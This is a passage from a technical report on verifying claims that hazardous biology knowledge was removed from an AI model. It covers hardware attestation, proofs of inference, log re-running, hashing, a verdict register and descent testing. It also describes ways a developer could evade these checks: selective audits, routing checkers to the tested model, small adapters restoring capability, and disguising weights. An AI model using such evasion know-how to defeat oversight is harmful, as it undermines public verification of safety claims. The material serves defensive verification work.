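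The first step is hard if the developer won't give the verifier the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by running the test inside protected hardware. The developer loads encrypted weights and the verifier loads encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware hashes both and runs the test. It then signs a statement linking the hashes to the score and publishes the statement in a public log. When the developer deploys the model, the server checks the weights' hash against the log and stops if it doesn't match.

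This arrangement would also protect a verifier's private questions from a developer who wanted to train on them. It suits automated tests best. Experts who spend weeks probing a model, or researchers who try several kinds of fine-tuning, would need a more flexible version.

### Where trust remains

A matching hash shows that two sets of weights are the same, but not what the model knows. Evidence of that has to come from the tests behind the verdict. Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits in protected hardware and publish only the favourable ones. The verifier should therefore prescribe the tests and their settings, and the log should record every run.

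Physical access is a more serious weakness. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted the signing keys of current protected hardware by tapping the connection to its memory with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia also says that its H100 chip's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

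A developer that runs its own data centre has the access and a possible motive. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, host the machines that run the audits. The same reasoning applies to the machines that serve customers.

Attestations can also fail verification when the model hasn't changed. If a chip maker finds a flaw in its firmware, it revokes the affected version, and certificates issued under that version are no longer accepted. The verifier then has to repeat the test on repaired hardware, which is another reason to keep an automated test that takes few resources to run.

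Finally, an attestation covers only the server that produced it. A developer could send customers who check attestations to the tested model and everyone else to another one. Software that automatically checks every connection would make this harder. Some companies also serve models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which attestation schemes built on confidential-computing GPUs don't cover (Song 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

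### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on a cloud service whose protected environments had no GPUs. Running a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion weights there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 for a 16-bit version on a GPU. Protection therefore roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounted for most of the 48-fold difference between the prototype and the GPU version.

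The prototype processed fewer than two tokens a second, which is far too slow for serving customers but fast enough for an occasional test. If WMDP's 1,273 biology questions take about 200 tokens each, running them all would take one machine about 38 hours and cost about 15 dollars.

Newer GPUs have built-in protection that reduces performance much less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection reduced the number of tokens the machine could produce by about 1 to 3 per cent. With standard software, the reduction was 30 to 40 per cent.

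Arithmetic runs at full speed in protected mode. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so software that sends many small instructions slows down most. In one synthetic test, producing a token took 181 instructions, and protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the instructions reduced that ratio to 1.04.

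Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and did not measure start-up or attestation time. However, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures, with an overhead of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. For a developer already using suitable chips, running overhead is no longer a strong argument against attestation.

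### Proofs of inference

A developer can avoid relying on a chip maker by proving mathematically that particular weights produced an answer. It publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights. The verifier still has to confirm once that the commitment matches the tested model.

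Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Producing a proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. The paper's own method commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it relies on weaker evidence about how different models' internal values differ instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

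Full proofs are getting faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per weight and token. By its figures, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model the size of the March model would take about 3.5 minutes with zkLLM, 3 to 5 seconds with Sable and 4 seconds with FlashProve, another recent system. The developers measured these rates on different models and chips. Sable does not yet hide the weights. Even FlashProve needs roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same text, according to Song.

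Song also points out that most of these systems generate proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real servers use rounded decimals. The two versions' results can diverge over a long answer, so an honest developer may be unable to prove what its server produced, and faster hardware won't solve this problem.

Song's alternative records the real computation and checks random pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding error. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

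(1 − σ)^k

A dishonest developer could retry in secret until the random choice missed the faults. Song allows for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the computation is wrong, 105 checks are enough, since 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, but if only a tenth is wrong, 691 are needed. The design makes three such sets of checks for each answer, which brings the totals to 315 and 2,073, so the stricter level requires about 6.6 times as many checks.

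By default, the system uses the looser level, which can accept an answer even when just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens, broke the rules. Song chose this limit with providers in mind who cut costs by substituting a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of the computation. But a developer hiding a restored capability could use an adapter confined to a few layers, which might bring back unlearned knowledge while leaving most of the computation unchanged. A verifier of removal claims would therefore need the stricter level or an even lower limit.

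The proofs also still take a lot of computation. Song's prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce one for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

### Re-running a sample of answers

A verifier who holds the March weights can use a simpler method, which is to rerun logged requests. The developer logs the full prompt, random seed and answer for every request, then publishes a hash of the log so that it can't edit the entries later. The verifier reruns a random sample of entries on the March weights and compares the answers. Song considers this method effective for anyone who has the weights, the full prompt and the seed, but customers of a closed model have only their own part of the prompt.

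If the developer used another model for 1 per cent of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those requests. If it diverted only virology questions to the other model, and those made up one request in 10,000, the chance would be 3 per cent. The verifier should therefore search the log for biology requests and check those first.

The verifier also has to match the original chips and software, or allow for small differences between machines. Customers would have to accept that an outsider might read their prompts.

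| Method | What users must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the server software and whoever has physical access | 1 to 3 per cent of output when well configured |
| Proof of inference | The mathematics, and the verifier's check that the commitment matches the tested weights | Tens of times the ordinary processing time |
| Re-running a sample | The verifier, and the completeness of the developer's log | One extra run for each sampled answer |

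For the March model's API, attestation is the most practical of these methods today. Re-running a sample of biology questions would be a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the chip maker.

### When a harmless conversion changes the hash

A hash is useful because it is sensitive to any change in a file, but this also causes false alarms. A developer can change the hash without changing the value of any weight by saving the weights in another file format, splitting them into smaller files or storing 16-bit numbers in 32-bit form.

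A hash of the weight values themselves, taken in a fixed order and with their names and shapes, does not depend on the file format. If a conversion loses no information, such as 16-bit to 32-bit, the verifier can also convert the weights back and compare their hash with the original. If they match, the verdict can cover the converted copy without a new test.

Rounding to 4 bits loses information, so nobody can reverse it. A verifier who has the March weights can rerun the compression program with the same settings and check whether the hash matches. A verifier without the weights can use the preparation step that Schnabl and colleagues designed, in which protected hardware loads the original model, compresses it, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the compressed version came from the original.

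A record of this kind proves where the compressed model came from but not how it behaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have a compressed version audited and then deploy the full one, which would be risky for a removal claim. In their tests, the 4-bit Llama model scored 51.4 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the 16-bit version scored 58.9 per cent, though the two also ran with different context lengths. If compression makes a model worse at everything, a low score on hazardous biology may understate what the full model knows. For unlearned models, the score can also overstate what the full model knows, since rounding sometimes restores what a developer removed.

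A list of approved conversions should therefore separate lossless changes, which keep the verdict, from rounding, which requires the short comparison described earlier.

Schnabl and colleagues note that the preparation step could also include fine-tuning. The hardware could then certify that the medical version started from the March weights and was trained only on a dataset with a particular hash. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight protected GPUs.

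Cryptographic proofs could establish the same facts without special hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving time per training step for a small adapter, so proving 500 steps would take about 2.3 hours. Neither method shows that the data was harmless, so the verifier still has to run the original filter on it.

### A register of verdicts

Users need somewhere to look up the hash they receive from a server. A register of verdicts could provide this, with one entry for each artifact. Each entry should contain

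- the hash of the weights and how the verifier computed it,
- the hashes of any parent models,
- the teachers, and whether each one had the hazardous knowledge,
- how the developer removed the capability, and what training data it has added since,
- the rest of the artifact, including its precision and tools,
- the tests, their results, who ran them and with what access,
- the date of the verdict, its expiry date and the events that would end it sooner.

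The register should also show the evidence for each fact, because users might otherwise trust them all equally. A verifier can measure a hash directly, and hardware can certify a conversion, but the list of teachers may rest only on the developer's word.

By December, the entries for the March model and its descendants might look like this:

| | March model | Silent update | Medical version | 4-bit version | Successor |
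|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A | Not disclosed | C | D | E |
| Parent | None | Probably A | A | A | None |
| Teachers | None | Unknown | None | None | A, and an unfiltered model |
| New training data | None since the filtered original | Unknown | Clinical notes and textbooks | None | New pretraining text and both teachers' output |
| Precision | 16-bit | Unknown | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tools and retrieval | None | Unknown | None declared | Chosen by whoever downloads it | Not yet declared |
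| Tests | Full verification in March | None | Original filter run on the new data, then tests to match | Short comparison with A | Full verification needed |
| Status | Valid until next March | Suspended | Suspended until tested | Valid for the weights if the comparison passes | No verdict |
| Ends early if | A new method draws out the knowledge | – | The developer trains it further | The verdict on A fails | – |

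An update can't make the entry for hash A wrong, because new weights have a new hash and need their own entry. The March verdict can still lapse on its expiry date, or fail if someone finds a better way to draw out hidden knowledge. If it fails, the register can use its parent records to immediately flag the medical and 4-bit versions, which contain weights derived from the March model, and then the successor, which was trained on the March model's text.

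A developer might want to delete an unfavourable entry. Imamura describes Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' design for a public ledger of claims about software, where people can add entries but nobody can remove them. In a register built this way, a failed verdict would remain visible after a later version passed. Developers may regard their teacher models and datasets as trade secrets, so the public entry could show only the hash, the tested settings and the status, while the verifier keeps the rest.

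### Two versions from one training run

Some removal methods leave the developer with two working models. For example, the model has the hazardous capability until the developer deletes its reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) or extra experts (Jin and colleagues). A developer might keep the full version for vaccine researchers and offer the reduced one to everyone else. The removal claim is true only of the reduced version, so it is false for any customers whom a routing mistake sends to the full version.

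OpenAI already keeps a different kind of pair, in which the two models differ in what they are willing to do. It gave evaluators both the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which lacks trained refusals. SecureBio asked both to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of DNA suppliers. The railfree version found a known but inconvenient method on most attempts, while the launch candidate refused. Nobody claimed to have removed knowledge from either version, but the result shows that the response to a request can depend heavily on which of two closely related models receives it.

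A file hash may not distinguish versions of a model that share the same file. In the modular design by Roland and colleagues, one file holds all four subject modules, and its hash is the same whichever modules are on. The attestation must therefore either list the active modules or contain a hash of only the weights in use. Adapters raise the same issue, so the hash should cover the base model and the adapter together.

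The verifier's regular hazardous questions are the best way to catch a mix-up between the two versions from outside, because the developer built them to behave alike on everything else. The questions should come from an ordinary account.

The developer can reduce the risk by encrypting the full version and controlling the key. noze describes a scheme that Anthropic and Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a key server releases keys only to machines whose start-up software matches an approved measurement. Its designers called it an early sketch. The developer could instead delete the full version, but could not prove that no copy remained.

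### Testing whether one model descends from another

Anyone can download the March model's 4-bit version, fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, uploaders fill in the name of the parent model themselves and can leave it blank, so a model with no listed parent may still have one. If the model's weights are published, a verifier can look for evidence of descent in them.

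The test relies on the arbitrary order of the units in a network's hidden layer. Reordering them, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs, so there is no particular reason for unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in another trained from different random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's units should still resemble the parent's units in the same positions.

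The verifier measures the average similarity between units in matching positions, then randomly reorders one model's units T times and measures it again each time. The probability of getting such a close match by chance, if the models are unrelated, is

p = (1 + number of reorderings that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 in the original order and close to zero in all 999 random reorderings. Then p = 1/1,000, which is strong evidence that the models are related.

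The verifier sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the limit for p. With a limit of 0.05, comparing one suspect model with 100 unrelated models in a register would produce about five false matches. To keep the chance of any false match near 5 per cent, the limit has to be 0.0005, and reaching a p that low takes at least 1,999 reorderings.

The formula doesn't give the rate of missed descendants, which depends on how much someone has changed the model. A verifier would have to measure that rate on models whose history is known.

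Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units before publishing it. The verifier can first pair the units that look most alike, but this search will find some resemblance even between unrelated models, so the simple formula for p no longer applies. The matrix changes that Bakman and colleagues used to build exact twins could disguise the weights more thoroughly.

A comparison of weights cannot detect distillation. A student that starts from random weights shares no units with its teacher, so the test would find no relationship between the successor and either of its teachers. The verifier could instead look for shared mistakes or unusual phrasing in their answers, but models trained separately on the same web pages also have much in common. A register therefore has to rely mainly on the developer's training records to identify a model's teachers.

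A match identifies which model the verifier should use as a baseline, but it doesn't automatically extend the March verdict to the new model, because the later training data remains unknown. The test can also expose a false removal claim. If a developer says it trained a model from scratch on filtered data, but the weights closely match those of an unfiltered public model, the developer almost certainly started from a model that had already learned the material.
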